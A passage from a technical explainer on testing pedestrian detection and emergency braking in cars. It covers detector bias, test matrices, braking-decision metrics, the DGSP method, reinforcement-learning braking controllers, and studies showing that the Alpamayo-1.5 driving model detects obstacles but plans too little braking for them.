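Something similar may have happened in two of the track tests. In the weather hall, the Mercedes CLA recognized a crossing pedestrian and began to brake, then stopped braking for no apparent reason. In one run of AAA's night test, the Malibu began braking 8.8 meters from the dummy and hit it at 35 km/h. In the next run, it began braking at 8.9 meters and avoided the dummy by 1.2 meters. A detection that dropped out after the first brake command would explain the difference, but so would a fault in the brake control, and AAA gives no cause.

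### Children and darker-skinned pedestrians

The evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults is fairly strong. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Martim Brandao's 2019 paper *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms* found that all 24 of the older methods it examined missed children more often. Part of the difference arises because children appear smaller in the image. ADAC's tests can't establish how large the difference is in cars on sale, because the adult and child scenarios used different reference speeds.

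Findings on skin tone are less consistent. In 2019, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that the detectors they tested were about 5 percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor occlusion accounted for the gap. An early version of the study by Li and colleagues put the gap at 7.5 points, but the published version no longer lists a skin-tone gap among its main findings, which concern age. The study's skin-tone comparison also uses much less data than its age comparison (3,513 labeled people against 20,115), because the visible skin in street images is often too small or too dimly lit to classify.

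All of these researchers tested research detectors on recorded camera images. A production car may also have radar, and failing to detect a distant pedestrian may not affect its braking. The results are a good reason to test a particular car for such differences, but they do not give its error rates.

### Turning the causes into a test matrix

A test matrix lists the conditions to stage and the combinations to run. It starts from the operational design domain. Suppose a system is meant for city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in dense fog. For each cause, the tester lists what a car could meet within those limits:

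| Cause | Conditions to stage |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight; low sun ahead; night with 20 lux, 10 lux or no street lighting; oncoming headlights |
| Clothing | dark; white; high-visibility vest; reflective workwear; reflective strips at the joints |
| Occlusion | open view; parked car; another pedestrian |
| Size | adult; child |
| Posture and load | walking; standing still; in a wheelchair; carrying a large bag |
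| Weather and sensors | dry; heavy rain; dirty camera window |
| Speed | 30 km/h; 50 km/h |

Testing every combination would take 4,320 tests, or 21,600 runs with five repeats of each, but the results for the Mazda show why testing one condition at a time is not enough. A common compromise is to test every pair of conditions together at least once, which takes at least 30 tests here. The tester then adds combinations of three or more conditions where the mechanisms suggest that their effects compound, such as a child in reflective clothing coming out from behind a parked car on an unlit street.

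For each test, the tester should record the distance at which the detector first reports the pedestrian, every image in which it then loses them, the times of the warning and the first braking, and the contact speed. The tester can then compare the detection distance with the stopping distance for that speed and road surface. It's also worth repeating ADAC's procedure to find the highest speed at which the car passes in each condition, because a car that passes at 50 km/h may fail at a slightly higher speed.

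A few repeated tests can expose a weakness but cannot show that a car is reliable. After five successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. ADAC's weather testers could stop after two runs if the results agreed, and after two successes the rate could be as high as 78 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above 10 percent takes 29 successes in a row.

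The results should stay separate for each condition. ÖAMTC's *Notbremssysteme für Rückwärtsfahrt*, the Austrian motoring club's score sheet for reversing brakes, puts a child on a ride-on toy in the same category as a parked vehicle. That category makes up only 20 percent of the overall grade, so a car could fail to detect the child every time and still get a respectable mark.

If the car fails in some condition, the developer can improve the system, lower the permitted speed there, or remove the condition from the operational design domain. Removing it only helps if the car can recognize when it has left the domain, so the test plan should include dense fog even if the domain excludes it. The tester then checks that the system detects the fog and alerts the driver or, in a driverless car, slows down or stops safely. After a fix, the tester should use some outfits and dummies that the developer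 has not seen. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage systems that work narrowly on those mannequins, and a test matrix that the developer knows in full would carry the same risk.

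## Separating detection errors that change the braking from those that do not

A test matrix like the one above will turn up many detection errors, most of which will not change the braking. Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and counts every object equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 meters away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 meters ahead on a collision course. A new version of a detector can therefore score higher by finding more parked cars, even if it misses more people in the road.

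### A three-level braking rule

To tell which errors matter, an engineer needs a rule that turns a list of detected objects into a braking command. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, use one that is simple enough to work out by hand. It considers every object within 80 meters that overlaps a corridor 2.4 meters wide, straight ahead of the car. For each one it computes the required deceleration, allowing for a delay of 0.4 seconds and a gap of 2 meters. At a speed v, an object at a distance r requires

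a = v²/(2(r − 2 − 0.4v))

If the object is approaching, the rule also computes (closing speed)²/(2(r − 2)) and takes the larger value. The largest required deceleration among all the objects sets the command. The car keeps its speed if this value is below 1.0 m/s², decelerates at 2.5 m/s² if it is at least 1.0 but below 3.5 m/s², and brakes hard at 6.0 m/s² if it is 3.5 m/s² or more.

Suppose a car is traveling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and its detector reports three stationary objects:

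| Object | Distance | In the corridor? | Required deceleration | Command it would trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car beside the lane | 10 m | no | 0 | keep speed |
| Pedestrian | 18 m | yes | 4.2 m/s² | hard-brake |
| Stopped van | 40 m | yes | 1.5 m/s² | decelerate |

The largest value is 4.2 m/s², so the car brakes hard and stops almost 6 meters before the pedestrian. If the detector misses the parked car or the van, the largest value is still 4.2 m/s² and the braking doesn't change. If it misses the pedestrian, the largest value drops to 1.5 m/s² and the car decelerates without braking hard. If the car held that command, it would reach the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. In all three cases the detector finds two of the three objects, so they would score the same on a simple count of detections.

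The rule requires no braking for an object outside the corridor, so a child running toward the road has no effect on the command until she is almost in front of the car. The rule also treats a moving car ahead as something to stop behind, so it requires more braking in traffic than a good driver would use.

### Scoring an error by the braking it causes

Kaul and colleagues measure each error as a physical quantity instead of sorting errors into those that change a command and those that don't. They start from the required deceleration, which they calculate from the closing speed and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For a missed object, they also account for its acceleration.

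False Speed Reduction is roughly the speed a car would lose by braking for an object that isn't there. It is calculated by averaging the deceleration the false object requires over the moments when it requires braking, then multiplying by how long the object persists. In one recording, a phantom vehicle stayed about 20 meters ahead for 19 seconds. It never required more than 1.6 m/s² of deceleration, but its False Speed Reduction was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

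The Maximum Deceleration Rate of a missed object is the highest deceleration it required of the car at any moment while the detector was missing it. One detector missed a vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, with a Maximum Deceleration Rate of 2.4 m/s². This figure probably understates the danger, because the car in the recording slowed and eventually stopped. A car that relied on the faulty detector might have kept its speed, and the required deceleration would have kept rising.

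Kaul and colleagues count a false object as critical if it causes a speed reduction of at least 2.5 m/s, and a missed object as critical at a deceleration of 4.0 m/s² or more. They applied these measures to three detection systems on two public datasets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and found that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds. The measures can also reverse a ranking based on error counts. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint system reported more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its false cars disappeared sooner and caused a third less false speed reduction in total.

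These results cover only cars and trucks, and they probably overstate the number of critical misses. The software first checks whether the car and the object could collide, but this check doesn't account for lanes or road edges. Roughly 90 percent of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 meters to the side. False Speed Reduction also gives more weight to how long the braking lasts than to how hard it is. In one scene, a phantom that called for gentle braking over 12 seconds scored nearly twice as high as one that called for braking at 6.4 m/s² over 1.5 seconds, although sudden hard braking is more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

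Both measures need a human-checked record of what was there, so a car can't compute them while driving. Kaul and colleagues recommend them for finding errors to examine further, not for certifying that a system is safe.

### When better detection makes the braking worse

If most errors are harmless, a more accurate detector may not brake any better. Pham Cong and Luong tested this by running the same detector, YOLOv8s, on each image at two resolutions, 320 and 640 pixels. They applied the three-level rule to both lists of objects and compared each command with the deceleration that the human-labeled objects required. Each command received a penalty:

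- the square of any shortfall in braking, plus 6 if the shortfall was 8 m/s² or more
- 0.12 times the square of any excess braking
- 0.02 times any change from the previous command

The decision value of the extra computation is the penalty at low resolution minus the penalty at high resolution. It is negative when the sharper image leads to a worse command. In one nuScenes image, the low-resolution pass missed a bus standing outside the car's path. The high-resolution pass detected the bus, but the software placed it inside the path, and the car braked hard unnecessarily. The penalty was 0.12 × 36 for braking 6 m/s² more than needed, plus 0.02 × 6 for the change of command, which gave a decision value of −4.44. The penalty for failing to brake when the scene requires 6 m/s² would be 36.

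Across all 850 labeled nuScenes scenes, the higher resolution changed the penalty in only 2,893 of 34,149 images, and increased it in 47 percent of those. Using it on every image cut the total penalty by 1.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from an 18 percent increase to a 17 percent reduction. Whether the net effect is good or bad depends on a few night scenes. The benefit was clearer, at 7 percent, when the requirement accounted for a car ahead that keeps moving and may brake.

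At higher resolution, a detector finds more real objects but also adds false ones. On a smaller set of nuScenes scenes, with the correct positions supplied for real objects, the detector had added a false object that affected the braking in 76 percent of the images where higher resolution made the braking command worse. In 62 percent of the images where the command improved, the detector had recovered an object that the car needed to brake for.

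Using the higher resolution for at most a fifth of the images, chosen with the results already known, would have removed 31 percent of the penalty. A real system has to predict which images would benefit. The programs that Pham Cong and Luong trained to do this recovered part of the gain, but most lost their advantage once their running time was counted.

The penalty depends only on deceleration, so a missed pedestrian and a missed bus receive the same penalty if both require the same braking. It also scores each image separately. When Pham Cong and Luong let simulated drives continue for 8 seconds after a change in perception, the single-image prediction matched the outcome in 57 percent of the 70 cases where the outcome changed, which is not clearly better than chance. Their method is still useful for checking a new version of a detector, because an engineer can replay recorded drives through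 both versions and examine every image in which the braking command changed, in either direction.

### Checking where an unseen object would matter

A missed pedestrian leaves no box in the detector's output, so the software has nothing to tell it where to look again. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, get around this by using the braking rule to choose where to look. Their method, Decision-Guided Speculative Perception (DGSP), works in four steps:

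1. The detector processes a small copy of the camera image, 320 pixels on its longer side, and the braking rule chooses a provisional command.
2. The software places a hypothetical object, the size of a car, at each point of a grid on the road ahead. It marks the points where a real object would call for stronger braking, and draws one rectangle in the image around them.
3. The detector processes that rectangle at three times the resolution. It does the same for an area around each detection that would justify the current command by itself, in case that detection is false or misplaced. The new detections replace the old ones in those areas.
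4. The braking rule runs again. If the command has changed, different places may now matter, so the software repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to check, up to a limit of three rounds.

In the example above, suppose the low-resolution pass finds the van but misses the pedestrian, so the provisional command is to decelerate. At 10 m/s, only an object within about 20 meters would change that to a hard brake. DGSP adds a margin by marking points where an object would require at least 60 percent of the hard-brake threshold, which extends the search to about 30 meters. The pedestrian is 18 meters away, so they are inside the rectangle. If the detector recognizes a person there at the higher resolution, the command becomes a hard brake. No stronger command exists, so the software then only has to confirm the pedestrian.

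Repeating the check matters most when the first command is based on a false detection. If a false detection triggers a hard brake, the software does not need to search for other objects in the first round. Once the closer look removes the false detection, the command changes to keeping the current speed, and a second round searches the road ahead. In tests on recorded drives, 4 to 12 percent of images needed a second round.

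### What the theorem guarantees

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, DGSP gives exactly the command that the detector would have produced by processing the whole image at the higher resolution. Two conditions concern the braking rule:

- Objects that would not change the command individually must not change it together.
- The command must stay the same if any detections that DGSP did not select for checking turn out to be false, even if one unseen object that would not change the command by itself is also present.

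The three-level rule meets both conditions exactly because it uses only the largest required deceleration. When the command is to decelerate, that value is between 1.0 and 3.5 m/s². Adding any number of objects that each require less than 3.5 m/s² cannot trigger a hard brake, and removing objects cannot cancel the braking as long as one that requires at least 1.0 m/s² remains. A rule that added the requirements would fail the first condition, since two objects requiring 0.6 m/s² each would trigger braking that neither would trigger alone.

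The other two conditions concern the images, and real images meet them only approximately:

- The detector must report the same objects, with the same positions and motion, from a cropped area as from the whole image. In practice, only 63 to 73 percent of detections from cropped areas closely matched one from the whole image.
- The checked areas must contain every object that the whole-image detector would find and that would change the command. The grid has gaps and uses only one size of hypothetical object, so some objects fall outside.

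The software does not test either condition while the car drives, so it cannot detect when the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the guarantee holds, the command can be wrong. If the detector would miss a pedestrian in the whole image at the higher resolution, DGSP can satisfy all four conditions and still miss that pedestrian.

### Results on recorded drives

Pham Cong and colleagues tested DGSP on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Argoverse-HD. DGSP gave the same command as whole-image detection in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of images while processing about a quarter as many pixels. Agreement is easy in most images because they require no braking, but it was still 95 to 96 percent where braking was required. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because shifting the image by one pixel changed the whole-image detector's own command in about 1 percent of cases.

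Agreement with another detector is weak evidence of safety if that detector is often wrong. Pham Cong and colleagues therefore also compared both methods with the human-labeled scenes, counting braking episodes, which are unbroken stretches of images that require braking. Recall is the share of required episodes in which the car braked. Precision is the share of the car's braking episodes in which braking was required.

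| Recorded drives | Whole image: recall | Whole image: precision | DGSP: recall | DGSP: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (147 required episodes) | 69% | 61% | 67% | 71% |
| Argoverse 2 (190) | 82% | 71% | 78% | 77% |
| Argoverse-HD (71) | 52% | 34% | 49% | 44% |

Whole-image detection failed to brake at all in 113 of the 408 episodes that required braking, and DGSP failed in 126. The real performance is worse, because braking in a single image of an episode counts as a success, however late or weak. DGSP missed 13 more episodes but cut false braking episodes from 203 to 129. That could be a good trade-off for driver-assistance AEB, but a driverless car with enough computing power might do better to process the whole image.

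Using the cameras' full resolution did not solve the problem, as recall was still only 65, 83 and 55 percent on the three collections. Training the detector further on driving images raised whole-image recall to 73, 88 and 59 percent but lowered precision on all three. These figures come from one small detector working with a single camera, so they are not estimates for cars on sale.

DGSP's results are weaker for pedestrians and cyclists than overall. It recovered 41, 51 and 75 percent of the objects requiring braking that the low-resolution pass had missed, but most of those were vehicles. The table gives the shares for pedestrians and cyclists alone.

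| Recorded drives | Pedestrians and cyclists missed at low resolution | Recovered by DGSP | Recovered by whole-image detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 87 | 39% | 38% |
| Argoverse 2 | 173 | 45% | 48% |
| Argoverse-HD | 191 | 24% | 21% |

More than half of these people stayed undetected with either method. A further experiment suggests that this is due more to the detector than to the choice of where to look. The researchers deleted detections of pedestrians and cyclists from the low-resolution pass, then ran DGSP. It recovered all 13 on nuScenes and 83 of 84 on Argoverse-HD, but only 28 of 41 on Argoverse 2. DGSP therefore usually looks in the right place, but the detector can still fail to recognize the person there.

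### The CARLA test

Pham Cong and colleagues also ran DGSP in closed loop, where braking changes what the camera records next. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they used 155 routes on which the car had to brake for vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles. They ran each method three times on every route, with different traffic each time, for a total of 465 runs per method.

| Detection method | Required braking episodes missed, per run | Unnecessary hard brakes, per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
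|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 320 pixels | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Whole image, 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| Whole image, 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Whole image, full resolution | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| DGSP | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

DGSP had significantly fewer unnecessary hard brakes than every other method, but three per run would still be far too many for a real car. Its lead over 960-pixel detection in missed episodes and collisions could be due to chance. When the same braking rule received the true positions of all objects, it made no unnecessary hard brakes and missed no episodes that required braking, so the errors came from perception.

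The collision counts leave out side and rear impacts and cases where the need to brake arose too late, which at 10 m/s means less than about 2.1 seconds before contact. They would therefore often leave out collisions with a child who runs out from behind a parked car. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes.

Pham Cong and colleagues caution that the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety." A separate program steered the car and set its target speed without accounting for other road users, so the test could not show whether the car would have approached more slowly or steered around someone. Each braking command also took effect in the same simulation step, without the delay of real processing and brakes. The published results combine pedestrians with cyclists and vehicles, so they do not show how often the car failed to brake for a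 pedestrian.

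## Checking whether the controller brakes for what it has detected

The fixed braking rule in the CARLA test made no errors when it was given the true positions of all objects. A learned controller may brake too late or too gently even when it has the pedestrian's exact position, so its response to correct information needs to be tested separately.

### Training a controller with rewards

Developers often train braking controllers by reinforcement learning. The controller tries commands in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the network so that its commands produce a higher total reward. The designer chooses the state (the information the controller receives), the actions (the commands available to it) and the reward.

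*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) describes an early controller of this kind, trained to brake for a pedestrian crossing a city street. Its input was the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chose one of four braking levels: 0, 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The simulator supplied the pedestrian's position with a little noise added, so the controller did not have to detect the pedestrian in an image.

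The controller is a deep Q-network. For each braking level, the network estimates the total reward the car would collect if it applied that level now and the best level at every later step, with later rewards counting for less. The car applies the level with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between each estimate and the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next step.

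The reward in each step consists of two penalties:

r = −(0.001x² + 0.1)Δv − (100 + 0.01v²) × [1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0]

Here x is the distance in meters along the road to the pedestrian, Δv is the speed lost in that step, and v is the car's speed, both in m/s. The first penalty discourages needless braking, especially far from the pedestrian. The second applies if the car comes within 3 meters of someone who is crossing.

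The reward weights determine how cautious the controller becomes. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 101 points. The penalty for stopping from that speed is about 26 points if the car brakes around 50 meters away, but only 2 if it brakes around 10 meters away. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, braking early is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 26 percentage points, compared with 2 for braking late. The reward therefore favors waiting to see whether the pedestrian steps out.

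Collisions became rare as training went on, so the network had few of them to learn from. Chae and colleagues stored collisions in a separate "trauma memory" and added 10 of them to every 32 ordinary examples. With this memory, training settled after about 2,000 simulated encounters, whereas the total reward kept fluctuating without it.

Chae and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials at each of 16 times to collision, measured from the moment the pedestrian began to cross. The car's initial speed was between 10 and 60 km/h. It never hit the pedestrian at 1.5 seconds or more, but did so in 0.7 percent of trials at 1.3 seconds, 19 percent at 1.1 seconds and 61 percent at 0.9 seconds. They attribute these collisions to the car going too fast to stop in time even with full braking. That is plausible, because a car braking at 9.8 m/s² from 60 km/h must start braking at least 1.03 seconds before the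 projected collision to stop 3 meters short, before adding any delay. When the pedestrian stayed on the sidewalk, the car always passed without stopping.

These results show that a network can learn to brake sensibly when it has the pedestrian's position. They provide no evidence about missed detections, and each simulated pedestrian either crossed at a steady speed or stood still.

### How the reward treats an unavoidable collision

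If a collision is certain, the controller should still slow the car as much as possible. Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty depend on speed for this reason, but with their weights the effect is small. Slowing from 15 to 10 m/s before an unavoidable collision reduces the collision penalty by 1.25 points. Braking adds a penalty of about 1 point around 10 meters away and 1.6 points around 15 meters away, so it may not reduce the total penalty.

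Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, compared two penalties for controllers that could steer as well as brake. One penalty was 1 point for each person involved in a collision, whatever the speed. The other was the estimated risk of death or severe injury. For a pedestrian hit at v km/h, they used

P = 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

This gives 1.5 percent at 30 km/h and 8.3 percent at 50 km/h, so the penalty for the faster collision is more than five times as large. Under the 2017 reward, it is about 1 percent larger.

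The injury-based penalty usually led to less harm than the flat penalty. With 0.5 seconds to collision at 20 m/s, the estimated risk to the pedestrian was 5.4 percent with straight-line braking, 2.5 percent with the flat penalty and 1.1 percent with the injury-based one. But at 30 m/s, the risk was lower with the flat penalty (2.9 percent) than with the injury-based one (3.5 percent). Both controllers received images in which the simulator had labeled every pixel correctly, so this was again a test with near-perfect perception.

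The reward in *How to Brake?* (2025) penalizes impacts with the vehicles ahead and behind in proportion to the square of the relative speed at impact, and it also penalizes abrupt changes in braking. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), collision penalties are among the most common reward terms, but they are "sparse", meaning the controller receives them only when it crashes. Designers can add a penalty for a short time to collision so that the controller also learns from near misses.

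### Pedestrians hidden behind vehicles

*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a more recent controller that works from camera images. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah trained it in CARLA to drive along a road where a stopped vehicle partly or fully hides a pedestrian about to use a crosswalk. One network labels each pixel of a grayscale image with a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or road. Software then combines a list of numbers describing the scene with visual features from another network. The list encodes what each object is, where it is and what is next to it, with extra weight on pedestrians in the road. The controller turns the combination into a single value between full braking and full throttle.

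The safety part of the reward is a penalty proportional to v²/d, where v is the vehicle's speed and d is the distance to the pedestrian, plus a fixed penalty for hitting them. If braking starts immediately, v²/d is twice the deceleration needed to stop within d. Another part of the reward grows with speed, and a third penalizes abrupt speed changes. Six written rules set the balance between safety and speed during training. Safety gets more weight when a pedestrian is on the road directly ahead, when one is on a crosswalk, or when a vehicle hides a crosswalk. Speed gets more weight on an empty road with no crosswalk and near a clear crosswalk.

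Asodia and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of traffic and visibility. The table gives the percentage that ended in a collision, first for a partly hidden pedestrian and then for a fully hidden one.

| Rules used in training | 10 pedestrians | 25 pedestrians | 50 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| Without the two crosswalk rules for safety | 91 / 89 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 97 |
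| Without the two crosswalk rules for speed | 8 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 4 |
| Without any of these four rules | 6 / 9 | 12 / 10 | 21 / 12 |

Removing only the safety rules made the results much worse, but removing the speed rules as well reversed most of that decline. The balance between the rules evidently matters more than their number. Removing only the speed rules made the car overcautious, and with 10 pedestrians and partial occlusion it failed to finish in time in 19 percent of trials.

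The scene description also affected the collision rate. With all six rules but only visual features as input, the rate with 50 pedestrians was 14 percent when the pedestrian was partly hidden and 12 percent when fully hidden.

The best version still had collisions in every condition. Five collisions in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 11 percent. The training and test scenes were also of the same type. The rules are used only in training and don't run in the car, so nothing enforces caution at a hidden crosswalk. In one run that Asodia and colleagues examined closely, the car briefly started to pull away while people were still crossing.

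An engineer has to look inside the network to tell whether such a controller failed to detect a person or detected them and didn't brake enough.

### An obstacle the network represents but does not avoid

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, ran this check on Alpamayo-1.5, an open driving model that NVIDIA released in March 2026. This vision-language-action model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), its training included reinforcement learning.

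Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes when such a model plans a path into an obstacle:

- The network's internal representation of the images may contain no usable information about the obstacle.
- The part that generates paths may be unable to produce a suitable stop.
- The information may be present and a stop possible, but the obstacle may have too little influence on the path.

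They call the last of these a perception-action binding gap. To test for it, they built pairs of scenes in CARLA that were identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 meters ahead. They used 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, with six kinds of object, and sampled six paths for each scene. Of these paths, 58.1 percent entered the obstacle's space. At six new sites, the figure was 65.0 percent.

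The network's internal representation of the images contained information about whether an obstacle was present. A simple linear classifier trained on that representation could tell scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly. Given one scene of each kind, it would rank them correctly 99.8 percent of the time. Yet paths entered the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 meters away. At 8 meters, most paths slowed nearly to a stop, but too late.

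These were open-loop tests, which score a single planned path in a frozen scene. A real car would replan as it got closer and might correct itself, so the researchers also ran closed-loop tests in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 meters ahead in 24 scenes, frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes that the car had completed safely without the added vehicle, 13 ended in a collision. When the obstacle was 8 to 24 meters away, stopping would have required 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² of deceleration, which is gentle braking.

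A second test used a vehicle already in the recording, because an inserted one might look unnatural to the network. This vehicle either drove on or stopped at a point along its recorded route. In 24 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. The car slowed by about 2 m/s more than when the vehicle drove on, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 scenes. It never hit the vehicle when the vehicle drove on.

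### The influence of past speed and written reasoning

The planned braking depended mostly on the car's past speed. Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The ratio was about 12 to 1 in a second set of 120 clips, which showed unusual events, including dense pedestrian traffic.

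This comparison needs some caution because any controller must know its current speed to plan a stop, so removing that information should have a large effect. In a further set of 273 real scenes, the distance the car planned to travel was correlated with its speed (0.65) but not with the distance to an object ahead (0.01). Most of those objects were parked cars that did not require braking, so a good driver might have shown a similar pattern. The stronger evidence is that the car braked too little for obstacles it needed to avoid.

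Training on recorded driving may encourage this dependence on past speed. In most recordings, a car's speed over the next few seconds is close to its speed over the last few. Human drivers also rarely approach a stationary obstacle at high speed, so the training data contain few examples in which maintaining speed would be a serious mistake, and standard tests on recorded drives contain just as few.

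Replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from another clip changed the planned forward motion less than removing any other input, including the cameras. In a separate test, the researchers rotated a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 meters, and it increased when it should have decreased. Rotating the vehicle also changed the images, so this test does not isolate the effect of the text.

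Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text of the model's explanation and kept the images fixed. For example, they replaced "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way was clear. They subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused, to allow for the effect of rewording alone. The edits moved Alpamayo-1.5's path at most 19.46 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. When the explanation specified left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance.

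This is disappointing because NVIDIA had tried to train for agreement between reasoning and action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), its report on the preceding model, describes rewards for good reasoning and for this agreement, which together raised a consistency score from 0.62 to 0.85. An engineer reviewing a log still can't assume that "stop for the pedestrian" in the text means the car planned to stop.

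### Steering the path away from the obstacle

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether Alpamayo-1.5 could plan a stop if the obstacle had more influence. The model generates a path by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in a series of steps. The researchers added a further adjustment to each step, without retraining the model or changing any of its weights. It pushes the path toward lower values of a hazard term, which grows as the planned path extends beyond a safe stopping point:

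safe distance = distance to the obstacle's center − half its length − allowance for the car's front end − safety buffer

For example, suppose the center of the obstacle is 20 meters away, half its length is 2 meters, the allowance is 4 meters, and the buffer is 2 meters. The safe distance is then 12 meters. A path that travels 18 meters is shortened toward 12 meters, while one that stops after 11 meters is left almost unchanged.

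With the obstacle's exact position and size, the share of paths entering it fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. At the original sites, all the remaining failures occurred at 8 meters, where a car or truck left no room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to 0.

This is good evidence that the model can produce a stop, though a strong enough intervention might make almost any path generator produce one. The unmodified model also planned to travel less than 8 meters in 20.1 percent of samples at the original sites, so it could already produce very short paths.

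The result does not show that the modified model drives well. The hazard term was always on in the closed-loop test, and the car typically stopped about 18 meters short of the vehicle. In the 273 real scenes, where most objects required no braking, the same term made the planned distance depend on how far away the object was. To avoid false braking, a usable system has to apply the term only when an object requires braking.

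The adjustment adds only 3.8 milliseconds, but generating the plan took 2.30 seconds in these experiments. A car at 50 km/h travels 32 meters in that time, so a system this slow could not brake soon enough for a pedestrian who steps out nearby.

### Reading the obstacle from the model itself

A real car does not have the exact geometry that the simulator supplied, so Cercola and colleagues trained small additional programs to estimate, from the model's image representation, whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was. At the new CARLA sites, a version that averaged information across the image reduced the share of paths entering the obstacle from 65.0 to 28.6 percent. It tended to overestimate short distances, which made the car stop too late. A version that kept track of where things were in the image reduced the share to 11.7 percent, fairly close to the 6.0 percent with exact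 geometry. It did not shorten the planned paths in matching scenes without an obstacle, though there were only 12 of these.

This version did not transfer to the closed-loop simulator, where the images look different. After retraining on those images, the programs could again detect vehicles and estimate their distance, but they still had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead normally, so using them to trigger braking would risk stopping the car in ordinary traffic. Cercola and colleagues also tried the written reasoning as a trigger. Adding it to their better detector raised the detection rate by only 0.9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 16.7 points.

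The closed-loop success therefore depends on information that the model cannot yet reliably provide. A separate guard could get this information from its own sensors, and NVIDIA sells parallel safety software that takes a similar approach. Other runtime corrections act on the finished command instead of on how the path is generated.

The study also covers only one version of the model in detail. Cercola and colleagues did not test the larger successor described in Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. They did find a similar weakness in Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words. It chose to slow or stop in 12 percent of cases whether or not there was an obstacle, even though it often described the stopped vehicle.

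### What is known about pedestrians

All the obstacles in the Alpamayo-1.5 study were stationary, and both closed-loop tests used stopped vehicles. The study does not measure how often the model would hit a crossing pedestrian. A pedestrian is smaller than a vehicle, and the model must predict where a crossing one will be. The hazard term would also need changes to handle crossing pedestrians, since it only makes the car stop short of a fixed point.

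In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on pedestrians. They erased pedestrians from real camera images and compared the paths that six driving models, including Alpamayo-1.5, planned with and without the person. They told the models the car was moving at 4 or 8 m/s, although the recorded car was often standing still. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in the image would have passed within 1 meter of where that person went. Including the pedestrian both moved the path and increased the clearance by at least half a meter in only 15 of these cases (1.9 percent).

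On another set of images, with the car's speed set to 8 m/s, Alpamayo-1.5's paths collided with the pedestrian in 11.2 percent of cases both when the pedestrian was visible and when they were not. Darkening the image changed the path about four times as much as removing the pedestrian did.

These results are consistent with the tests with stationary obstacles, but they are open-loop and cover only the first 2.5 seconds of each plan. A car might still brake later, or correct its path when it plans again. Setting the speed to 8 m/s for images taken from a stationary car also gives the model conflicting information. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the models represented the pedestrians internally, so the lack of response could come from poor perception, poor use of what the models perceived, or both.

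### Finding out why a car did not brake

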